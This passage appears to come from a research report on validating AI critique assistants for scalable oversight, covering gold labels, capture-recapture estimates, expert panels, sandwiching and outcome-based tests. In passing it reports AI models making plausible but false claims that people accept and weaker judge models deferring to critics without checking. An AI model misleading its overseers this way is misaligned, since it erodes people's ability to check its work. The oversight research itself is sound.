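Adjudication caught oversights and also exposed grey areas in the official definitions of severity, so the specialists agreed on more precise ones. They said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. Adjudicators of summaries would likewise have to decide how important a missing detail must be before its absence counts as a flaw. Their gold labels would then depend partly on a definition they developed while adjudicating, which is another reason to write it down.

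### Second readings of text

Lapses are also common in text. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine-translated news. Translators then reviewed a completed set of annotations and could delete, change or add error marks. The researchers didn't tell them whether the annotations were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's.

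| Source of the first annotations | Errors deleted | Errors added |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 25–29% | 174–202% |

The percentages are relative to the errors already marked, and the ranges cover two language pairs, Chinese–English and English–German. Translators who reread their own work marked at least 30% more errors. Some of these may reflect a stricter mood on the second day, but many must be errors that the translator was able to see but had missed the first time.

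Riley and colleagues had no answer key to show whether the second reading made the annotations better, so they checked whether two separate groups of translators agreed more closely after it. On a 0-to-1 scale of how far their marked passages coincide, agreement rose from 0.306 to 0.359 for Chinese–English and from 0.324 to 0.394 for English–German. Using separate groups was a good choice, because two people who have edited the same list would agree partly because of the shared list. But all the translators did this kind of work regularly and used the same error scheme, so they could agree more closely while still missing the same errors.

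Second readers also let some false errors through. The researchers added fairly crude sham critiques to some of the annotations by randomly marking one or two words that no translator had objected to. On average, the second readers kept 12.8% of these false errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. Most translators kept fewer, but one kept 78.8%. Having a second reader revise somebody else's list therefore does not replace having them make an independent one.

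Human labels can also omit many real errors. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers reviewed a sample of errors that language models had marked, without knowing the source of each mark. The marks they judged correct overlapped only 24% with the human annotations under a strict matching rule and 51% under a looser one. Some of this gap arises because people and models mark the same problem differently, but the human annotators probably also missed some errors.

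Because people's lists differ so much, it helps to know how well a second group of people would score against the same labels. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) makes this comparison for errors in summaries, and reports that none of the language models it tested matched the human labels as closely as the second group did. The comparison makes a critic's low score easier to interpret, though a critic could still score lower than the second group because it reported real flaws that both groups missed.

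### Estimating the flaws nobody found

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists to estimate how many flaws neither of them found. Biologists developed it to count animals. They mark and release one catch, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the population.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 flaws in a text, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second reviewer's 24 flaws, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found 75% of all the flaws, the total is 40:

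estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The reviewers have listed 36 different flaws between them (30 + 24 − 18), so about 4 remain unseen.

Now suppose the same critic helped both reviewers, who again find 30 and 24 flaws, but with 22 in common. Together they have listed 32 flaws, four fewer than before, and if the text contains 40, they have missed eight. But the estimated total falls to 30 × 24 / 22, or about 33, so the list looks nearly complete. This happens because the critic drew both reviewers' attention to the same flaws.

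Software engineers adopted the method to decide when they could stop checking a program. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) attributes the first version to Mills, who used planted defects as the marked animals in 1972. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In 1973, Basin replaced them with the defects that a first tester had found.

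*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the first use of capture-recapture in *software inspections* to 1992. In these inspections, people read a document or program to look for defects. The first team had no document with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This check was circular in the same way as validating a critique assistant against the raters it helps, because inspectors who had missed a defect could not tell that the estimate should be higher.

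Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. One document had 29 known defects and another had 27. They calculated estimates for every possible group of inspectors and compared them with the known totals. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. For some documents, the known defects were the ones found later in development, so the true totals may have been even higher.

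In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software development doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They corrected the estimates with a factor based on experience. In *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, Padberg (2002) summarised earlier studies as showing that the estimates were "far too unreliable".

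The errors tend to go in this direction because raters share a blind spot. In the example with 200 flaws, 40 of which are invisible, two raters each find 120 of the visible ones, with 90 in common. The estimate is 120 × 120 / 90 = 160, which is the number of visible flaws. Their combined list has 150, so only 10 seem to be missing when the true number is 50. Allowing for differences in difficulty helps with flaws that people seldom find, but the overlap can't be used to estimate how many flaws nobody can find.

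False alarms raise the estimate. The raters in the running example each flag 160 summaries and agree on 74. Putting those raw flags into the formula gives 346 flawed summaries instead of 200, because false alarms add to both lists but rarely to the overlap. Adjudicators should therefore remove spurious critiques before anyone calculates the estimate.

Replacing one or both human reviewers with language models may make things worse. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and models named the limitations of cancer research papers. The experts mostly raised different, complementary points, while the models tended to raise the same ones. This overlap could partly reflect broader coverage, since each model often combined points that different experts raised. But if the models share a blind spot, their close agreement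 would make the formula's estimate of missed flaws too low.

For critics, capture-recapture is most useful as a warning that gold labels are incomplete. If adjudicated lists from separate reviewers barely overlap, the labels probably miss many flaws. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the labels are complete, especially with only two or three reviewers.

### Pressure to agree

Discussion lets one person point out what the others missed, but it can also pressure someone into giving up a correct objection. The pressure is greater when the reviewers must reach a consensus, or when one person is senior or designed the study.

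Neither Im nor Krause and colleagues measured this pressure. The retinal study offers some reassurance. In 22 cases, at least two specialists who had seen no disease changed their minds, so dissenters could evidently persuade their colleagues. But the published figures don't show how often a dissenter who was right gave way.

The tau2-bench labels are more open to doubt. The two annotators were colleagues, one of them had designed the study, and they resolved all 80 disputes even though they had often disagreed about policy. They may have reached agreement through careful discussion, or one may have deferred to the other. Im released both annotators' original labels, so other researchers can check whose view prevailed. If the designer's did in nearly every dispute, that would be a reason to suspect deference, though not proof of it.

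Adjudicators can reduce group pressure by exchanging anonymous written reasons before they meet and by recording their final verdicts privately. Alternatively, a third judge could settle the disputes alone. This avoids group pressure, but the judge's mistakes go directly into the reference standard, so the judge should also give reasons and be free to leave items undecided.

New annotators can test whether a consensus makes sense to people who didn't help reach it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes giving two new people the same instructions after the reference labels are finished. They should know the subject, label only a small sample and have no time limit, so that as few of their errors as possible come from carelessness. The paper treats the remaining errors as a sign that the task is ambiguous. When validating a critique assistant, those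 errors could equally mean that the adjudicators
settled on a rule they never wrote down, or got an item wrong.

### The cost of gold labels

Im's 360 final labels took 960 separate judgements (720 in the first round and 240 in the second round on policy), followed by 80 joint decisions. In the running example with independent lapses, three raters would each read 1,000 summaries and disagree on about 258 of them. If all three reread those, the total is nearly 3,800 readings, almost four times as many as one ordinary rating per summary would need. Matching critiques and writing justifications would take additional work.

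OpenAI's 2022 project gave up its five-rater standard because it required too much labelling. But validating a critic doesn't require gold labels for every answer. To choose their model's settings, Krause and colleagues adjudicated only 3,737 photographs, a set 0.22% the size of the training set. A critic's developers could likewise adjudicate a few hundred randomly chosen answers and use ordinary labels for the rest.

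### When adjudicators can use a critic

Adjudicators who work without a critic may miss real flaws that only a critic would find. Letting them use one could improve the labels, and Riley and colleagues have some evidence that it does. Translators who began with an automatic system's annotations worked slightly faster and agreed more closely with annotations that other translators had made and reviewed without automatic help. On the same scale as before, agreement rose from 0.332 to 0.375 for Chinese–English and from 0.368 to 0.428 for English–German.

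This is better evidence than higher agreement among assisted translators would be, because the people they were compared with had not seen the system's suggestions. But one of the two automatic systems had been trained on earlier human annotations in the same error scheme, so it may have steered translators towards the errors that people usually mark. The comparison again relies on human labels, so translators would get no credit for errors that only the automatic system had found.

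The critic under test should stay out of the first round. Once the raters have locked their independent lists, adjudicators could consider the critic's additional claims, mixed with the raters' claims and with the sources hidden. The study would then report two scores for the critic, one against the labels from people alone and one against the expanded labels. The difference between them would show how much of the critic's apparent success depends on people accepting claims that no rater had made unprompted.

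The expanded labels would be unfair to any other critic whose claims the adjudicators didn't see. If critic A adds six valid flaws to the list, it gets credit for all six, but critic B might find six different flaws that are just as real and the study would count them as spurious. Every critic in a comparison should therefore contribute its claims to the same pool.

Researchers can also measure how much a critic influences the people who use it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) calculates the share of AI-suggested tags that human annotators also give, both when they see the suggestions and when they don't. The second figure shows how often people would have chosen the same tags anyway. With critiques, the difference between the two figures would show how many claims adjudicators accept only because they have seen them. Some of those claims would be real flaws from the shared blind spot,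 and others would be persuasive mistakes. Researchers could estimate how many are mistakes by including sham critiques in the same pool.

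## Expert panels with more time

A panel of experts can supply a reference standard that the assisted raters had no part in defining. The raters judge a set of answers with and without the critic, and the experts judge the same answers without seeing the critiques. The experts know the subject better than the raters, have more time, or both. If the critic moves the raters' judgments closer to the experts', the raters' own idea of a flaw can't explain the gain.

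The two hypothetical critics each added 36 accepted critiques per 100 answers, but half of the first critic's were spurious and none of the second's were. An expert panel can tell them apart. Suppose the experts have listed 90% of the real flaws and nothing false. About 16 of the first critic's accepted critiques will match their list, and about 32 of the second's will.

This comparison becomes unreliable if the experts miss valid points that the critic finds. If their list contained only half of the second critic's valid points, 18 of its 36 would match, and that critic would look about as bad as the first one despite making no false claims. The design therefore depends on how much better the experts are than the raters at finding flaws, particularly those the raters overlook.

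### The sandwiching proposal

AI researchers call this design *sandwiching*, after a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts join only at the end, to judge how well the non-experts did.

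*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates this with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, and clinicians would check the result.

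Keeping the experts out until the end lets researchers practice for tasks where no expert is good enough to check the model. They would keep improving their method until non-experts could get good results on the first attempt, without correction. They could then have more confidence in using it on tasks that experts can't check. Bowman and colleagues suggest testing critique assistants, among other methods, in this way.

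Their own first test was simpler. Ten people, five for each of two tasks, answered 100 multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant and a different 100 alone. One task used MMLU, a collection of questions mostly from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes per question. The datasets' answer keys replaced the experts.

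| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored about as well as the model did alone. The assisted participants scored roughly ten points higher than the model's best result, which suggests they were catching many of its mistakes. According to their notes, some asked the model for a quotation from the story and checked it, while others asked about each answer option separately, resetting the conversation in between. A study of critics could likewise test whether assisted raters agree with the experts more often than unaided raters do, and more often than the critic does alone.

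The participants also became too confident. On MMLU, the assistant raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Their pooled answers had the highest possible confidence on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

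Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which real raters of open-ended text never do. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. The assistant was a 2022 model, so the result is better evidence about the design than about what assistance can do today.

### Knowledge and time as separate ingredients

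The two tasks limited people in different ways. Many MMLU questions require specialised knowledge, and the participants couldn't search the web. The QuALITY questions require only a careful reading of the story, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes. With five minutes and no assistant, four people's pooled answers were right 50.0% of the time. The published figure for a team with no time limit is 93.5%. Different people produced the two figures, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the effect of the time limit, but the limit probably explains most of it.

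Judging summaries of stories is more like QuALITY than MMLU. OpenAI's raters in 2022 spent about six minutes on each task. Any good reader who is paid to read a 3,000-word story twice could serve as an expert on it. Researchers could then test the critic by checking whether a rater with six minutes and a set of critiques reaches the same conclusions as that expert does in an hour.

More time helps less when a text depends on knowledge the reader lacks. A layperson could reread a summary of a surgical paper all afternoon without noticing that it confuses two procedures. Web access would help with some of these flaws, but only if the reader suspects there is something to look up.

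To find out whether expertise or extra time matters for a given kind of text, researchers could recruit specialists and ordinary readers, then set a short time limit for half of each group and no limit for the other half. None of them would see the critic's output. If the ordinary readers with no time limit find the same flaws as the specialists with no limit, the researchers can use ordinary readers as the panel, which is cheaper. Flaws that only the specialists find would show where specialist knowledge is necessary.

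Researchers should also measure how well each person does unaided. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups, one participant did far better unaided than the rest, scoring 84% on MMLU against an average of 57% for the other four, and 89% on QuALITY against 49%. Both participants beat the model's best result, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them kept the model more capable than the participants, as sandwiching requires, but also removed the people assistance was least likely to help.

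### How experts marked the errors in FindTheFlaws

An expert reference for testing critics has to record specific flaws as well as whether each answer is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. Each contains long answers that experts have checked, with notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones.

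The dataset closest to open-ended critique is CELS, which covers contract law, evidence law, Lojban and surgery. Two OpenAI models wrote 452 arguments, half of them for the wrong answer to a question. At least two experts reviewed every sentence and noted anything illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. They worked independently on all but five questions, often consulted the internet and sometimes asked colleagues. For surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected to it, as correct if neither did, and as ambiguous if only one did. The legal questions had three reviewers, and a sentence needed objections from two to count as flawed.

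These experts often disagreed. In surgery, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences and only one objected to another 479, so 44% of the sentences that drew any objection were in dispute. Recchia and colleagues left the disputed sentences out when they tested models. This makes the answer key more reliable, but it makes the test easier than real criticism, where a critic also has to decide what to say about such sentences.

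For another dataset, clinicians answered 319 five-option medical exam questions and evaluated GPT-4's long answers to them. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4 usually disagreed with the official answer key. The clinicians could search online and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. Even so, individual clinicians matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered matched it.

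Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether those 97 questions were too hard, whether the key was wrong, or whether the doctors, who were mostly based in the UK, were applying different standards of practice from those used in the American exam. They marked all 97 as unreliable and kept the 222 on which at least one clinician had agreed with the key. This is a sensible guard against a faulty key, but it also discards any question on which the key was right and both clinicians were wrong, which is where clinicians most need a critic.

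The clinicians were also poor at rejecting GPT-4's mistakes. On the 222 questions, a single clinician recognised only 44% of the flawed answers as flawed and judged 58% of all answers correctly. Rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time.

Part of the problem may have been that clinicians deferred to the model. For the last 170 questions, the researchers warned them that GPT-4 did badly on this set. The clinician who had worked on every question then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The warning made no significant difference to the other clinicians. The researchers didn't randomise who received it, so practice or a change in the questions could explain the improvement, but it isn't safe to assume that experts are immune to a fluent argument. A panel could reduce this risk by answering each question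 before reading the model's answer.

Experts also agree that something is wrong more readily than they agree on what it is. The table compares experts' verdicts and explanations with the reference annotations.

| Dataset | Verdict matched the reference | Explanation named the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about computer programs | 92.2% | 59.6% |
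| Law | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The second column covers only flawed items, and some of the mismatches may be mistakes by the language model that judged whether two explanations meant the same thing. Still, the law figures matter for validating a critic, because an expert who correctly calls a sentence flawed may be objecting to something different from what the reference describes. If a study checks only whether raters and experts both marked a summary down, a spurious critique can get credit because the summary has another flaw.

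### Fifty-one students and fifty knees

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same assisted judgements against two different expert standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student did this once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order and 28 days apart.

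In the assisted session, students first recorded their own diagnosis. They then saw the classifier's verdict, a confidence score and a heat map of the image areas that had influenced the verdict, and could change their diagnosis. A written critique differs from this output because it makes a specific claim and may argue for it. The 50 images came from a public repository, and the researchers had selected them so that the classifier's verdict matched the repository's label on 35. The classifier had been trained on other images and labels from that repository.

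Assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the repository's labels (p = 0.002). The diagnoses they made before seeing the classifier's output were no more accurate than those from the unaided session, so the gain came from seeing that output.

The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images independently on the standard five-grade scale. The panel didn't see the repository's labels, the classifier's output or the students' answers. When members disagreed about whether an image was healthy or diseased, or gave it the doubtful middle grade, they settled the grade in a meeting. They graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful. On the other 27, assistance raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.178).

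The higher percentages don't mean the students were better than they had seemed. The panel considered 21 of the 27 knees diseased, so a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%.

The two results differ in their images as well as their labels, so they don't establish that better labels exposed a false gain. The researchers therefore ran the comparison in several other ways. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means assistance improved the odds of a correct diagnosis.

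| Reference standard | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel | The 27 it could decide | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository | The same 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | The 23 it couldn't decide | 1.37 | <0.001 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

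On the 27 images that the panel could decide, there is no significant gain with the repository's old labels either, so most of the change came from which images the researchers scored. The students' diagnoses before and after they saw the classifier's verdict support this. With the repository's labels, seeing the verdict raised accuracy by 4.9 points on all 50 images and by 2.5 points on the 27. With the panel's labels, the gain on those 27 fell to 1.5 points. Leaving out the doubtful images thus accounts for 2.4 of the 3.4 points lost, and relabelling for the remaining 1.0.

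The last two rows of the table are a more direct test of the labels, because they include all 50 images. Neither way of counting the doubtful images produces a clear gain. The original gain came mostly from images that the panel couldn't classify, where the classifier had steered students towards the repository's labels. The students learned something real if those labels are right, but only the repository's conventions if the images are indeterminate. A critic trained on raters' labels could produce the same kind of gain on debatable flaws in summaries.

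Baltay and colleagues don't claim the panel was right. Its members agreed only slightly on the five grades (a kappa of 0.181), although they were usually within one grade of each other. On the simpler question of healthy or diseased, kappa was 0.381. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so it may just have been stricter. The members settled disputed images by discussion, without a fixed rule, so images with identical sets of individual grades sometimes received different final grades.

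The study also doesn't show that assistance was useless. With only 27 images, the panel's odds ratio has an uncertainty range of 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the original estimate of 1.23. Two other analyses of those images found small gains that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). It is clearer that the two expert standards led to different results for the same students, and the data don't show which standard to believe.

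### Who sits on the panel, and how it decides

Radiologists have studied how much a panel's membership matters, partly because they face the same problem when they test computer aids. Doctors generally don't biopsy or remove small lung nodules, so studies often use a panel's unanimous or majority verdict in place of the unknown truth (Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2004, *Gold standards and expert panels*).

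CancerNetwork's *CAD interpretation system proposed* describes an experiment in which four chest radiologists marked possible nodules on 25 CT scans. Two served as the panel, and the researchers scored the other two against it, then repeated this with different pairs. *"Truth" and Radiologist Performance* (Armato, MacMahon and colleagues, 2007) reports that, with two-person panels, radiologists detected from 24.7% to 100% of the "true" nodules, with an average of 68.0%.

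A later study, *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009), used panels of two and three radiologists. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89 depending on how the researchers put the panel together, even though the scans and the four radiologists' marks stayed the same. The study concludes that even experienced radiologists may not perform well when other experienced radiologists define the truth.

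The rule for combining experts' lists can change a critic's score just as much. Suppose two experts each list 30 flaws in a set of summaries, with 18 in common. The reference contains 18 flaws if both experts must agree and 42 if one is enough. A critic reports 30 flaws, of which 15 are on both lists, 10 are on only one list and 5 are on neither.

| Rule | Flaws in the reference | Critic's precision | Critic's recall |
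|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts must list the flaw | 18 | 50% | 83% |
| One expert is enough | 42 | 83% | 60% |

Under the first rule, the critic seems thorough but unreliable. Under the second, it seems reliable but misses a lot.

How a study treats undecided cases can also change its conclusions. In the knee study, *over-reliance* meant accepting a wrong verdict from the classifier. When the researchers left out the doubtful images, every such error was a student accepting that a diseased knee was healthy. When they counted the doubtful images as healthy, 247 of the 354 errors were students accepting that knees counted as healthy were diseased. Baltay and colleagues therefore don't treat the direction of over-reliance as a finding about the students. Switching reference standards even changed which personality trait was most closely associated with accuracy.

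Researchers often say little about their panels. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies and found 17 different combinations of procedures for reaching a decision. Three-quarters of the studies that gave the size of their panel used only two or three people. Only 29 of the 81 reported how they handled disagreements, and 83% left out information that other researchers would need to repeat the procedure. The review did not measure how these differences affected the results.

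Showing a panel the result of the test under study risks incorporation bias, but Bertens and colleagues point out that withholding it can make a wrong diagnosis more likely. In two of the studies, panels decided first without the result and then again with it. Adjudicators could do the same with a critic's claims.

Researchers can also check whether a study's conclusions depend on who is on the panel. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, six specialists formed two panels of three. Each panel diagnosed its own share of the patients, and both diagnosed a random 20 so that the researchers could compare the panels. The panels saw almost none of the results of the tests under study. To validate a critic, two panels could judge the same few dozen summaries. If the critic's measured benefit is large against one panel's judgments and absent against the other's, the results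 reflect the panels more than the critic.

### The limits of expertise

Experts may apply a different standard from the one the raters were told to use. One of the two Lojban reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions, saying that neither answer was grammatical. The other, who had chaired the committee that defined the language, replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking that kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. More time wouldn't have settled this disagreement. In the later version of the benchmark by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), only 120 of the 192 Lojban arguments count as reliable.

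The same could happen with summaries. If raters are told to check whether a summary answers a question about the setting, a literary scholar on the panel might still mark it down for ignoring the story's irony. An assisted rater who correctly followed the instructions would then disagree with the expert. Giving the panel the same written instructions as the raters should prevent most of these disagreements. The panel could record any other objections separately, since they may show that the instructions overlook something important.

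For an ordinary story, it isn't clear who the experts are. A reader who has spent an hour on the text can say with authority whether a date is wrong or a character is missing, but has only a more considered opinion on whether the summary gives a subplot too much space. Similarly, Bowman and colleagues' participants found the assistant more helpful on factual questions about the stories they read than on questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things or read too much into weak hints. A panel can catch inventions by checking the text, but if careful readers still disagree about the interpretation, a majority vote doesn't make the minority wrong.

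Models can also overtake the experts, and sandwiching works only while the experts are better than the model. On the medical exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found in 2025 that almost all the models outperformed individual clinicians, both at telling flawed answers from correct ones and at identifying the flaw. A panel of several clinicians might have done better than one. Lojban was the exception, with experts well ahead of every model, but those models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

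Once a critic is better than the panel, flaws the panel misses count against the critic, just as flaws missed by ordinary raters do. Researchers can restore the panel's advantage by testing a weaker critic, or by giving raters so little time that a patient reader still knows much more than they do. Recchia and colleagues suggest a similar approach that uses weaker models as judges. Such experiments can show whether critiques help people who know less than the panel, but not whether the strongest critic's new findings are real.

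Experts can still check those findings when they can verify each claim, as with the errors in FrontierMath. But an expert who reads the critique is no longer an independent reference. Even with medical training and half an hour per question, the clinicians accepted more than half of GPT-4's flawed answers.

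## Checks against outcomes instead of opinions

A program that fails its tests is wrong even if nobody has noticed the bug. Running a program, checking a proof or waiting for a later event can show which answers are flawed, so raters and experts don't have to decide. Researchers can hide the outcome from people, ask them to judge each answer with and without the critic's help, and count how often their judgments are correct.

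Counting correct verdicts also exposes the harm that spurious critiques do. Suppose a rater sees two programs and has to pick the one that passes its tests. The critic objects to the failing program with probability *s* and to the passing one with probability *f*. If the rater has nothing else to go on, picks the program without an objection, and guesses when the critic objects to both or neither, then

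chance of a correct pick = ½ + (*s* − *f*) / 2

A critic that objects to 80% of failing programs and no passing ones brings the rater's accuracy to 90%. Accuracy drops to 60% if the critic also objects to 60% of passing programs, and to 50%, no better than guessing, if it objects to 80% of them. All three critics would get the same score on a test of recall on planted bugs.

Raters can reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. A false complaint about the failing program, for example, also leads them to choose the right program. Accurate verdicts are therefore evidence that the critiques help people judge, but not that each critique is valid.

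### Two programs and twenty minutes

In an appendix to the CriticGPT paper, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind. They used hard problems from a dataset similar to Code Contests, DeepMind's collection of competitive programming problems. ChatGPT seldom solved them, so the researchers sampled it many times until they had pairs of solutions, one that passed the test suite and one that failed. Contractors from the project's usual pool had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code. In the assisted condition, they also saw a critique of each solution.

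The contractors were slightly more accurate with the critiques, but the difference could have been chance. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Yet in the same project, critics caught far more inserted bugs than human reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, because it made only one attempt at each critique, while finding a correct solution had taken many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries probably doesn't understand it well enough to tell, in one try, which of two solutions is right.

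This explanation is plausible, but the researchers barely tested it, and the two experiments differ in other ways. Contractors who reviewed code in the main experiments could run it and spent about fifty minutes on each example. The inserted-bug results also depended on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, so invented bugs weren't penalised. When a contractor has to choose between two programs, an invented bug in the correct program can cancel out a real one in the other.

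The critic was an early version without the search step that later made CriticGPT's critiques more thorough, so the experiment is weak evidence about the finished CriticGPT and almost no evidence about critics today. McAleese and colleagues still thought the design was promising, because they could make the choice hard for people and would see a clear benefit if a critic was good enough.

### Later critics on tasks with known answers

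*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar test with a weaker language model in the rater's place. A stronger model solved a competitive programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2 and argued for its solution. In one condition, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, and the programming problem's tests or the puzzle's hidden answer showed whether that judgement was right.

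The table shows how the judge's score changed when the judge saw the critic's argument as well as the solver's. The score is macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
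| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that benefited and those that didn't. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the unassisted judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the judge did less checking when it had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

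Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. The judge seems to have adopted the critic's verdicts without improving on them. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, by contrast, people did better than the model that helped them. If an assisted judge only matches its critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict.

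People can benefit from AI help on competitive programming, although the help in the clearest example wasn't a critique. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 30 programmers tried to repair faulty programs from GPT-4. When a model had first split the program into simpler pieces, each with a description, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs instead of 30.0%, and experts 90% instead of 56.7%. Unit tests determined whether a repair had worked. Repairs could take more than an hour, so the 20-minute limit in the CriticGPT experiment may have hidden some of the benefit of assistance.

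In the same study, people who judged by intuition which way of splitting a program would make it easier to repair were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Raters who score critiques for helpfulness without using them may be no better at telling which ones help.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) tested more directly how critiques affect people's accuracy. Graduates answered difficult exam questions alone, with two AI answers to compare, or with those answers and two AI critiques of them. The researchers scored the responses against the official answers.

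| Exam and model | Alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. The percentages fit a test of 64 questions, which would mean the critiques added two, one and five correct answers. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which covers two other experiments with human judges, also concludes that it is hard to help people who can already see an AI's answer and know the AI is usually right.

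More computation helps critics find errors, as McAleese and colleagues suspected. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had an OpenAI model review 110 programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The model flagged 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in at least one of eight readings. Over the eight readings, it flagged 16.0% of the correct programs, so rereading also added false alarms.

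### What hidden tests leave undecided

In Dong's study, reviewers from three model families never flagged 57 of the 110 failing programs. Two AI raters later agreed that 44 of the 57 failed because of something the written task didn't specify. For example, a task might ask for the most common word in a text without mentioning ties, while a hidden test expects the tied word that comes first alphabetically. A program that returns a different tied word fails the test, but no reviewer could have known from the task that it was wrong.

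Dong planned this analysis only after seeing the results, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that had run the study, so the share is uncertain. But the same problem appeared in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, where experts found tests that rejected correct code. A test suite is also a reference standard written by people, and it contains their assumptions about what the program should do.

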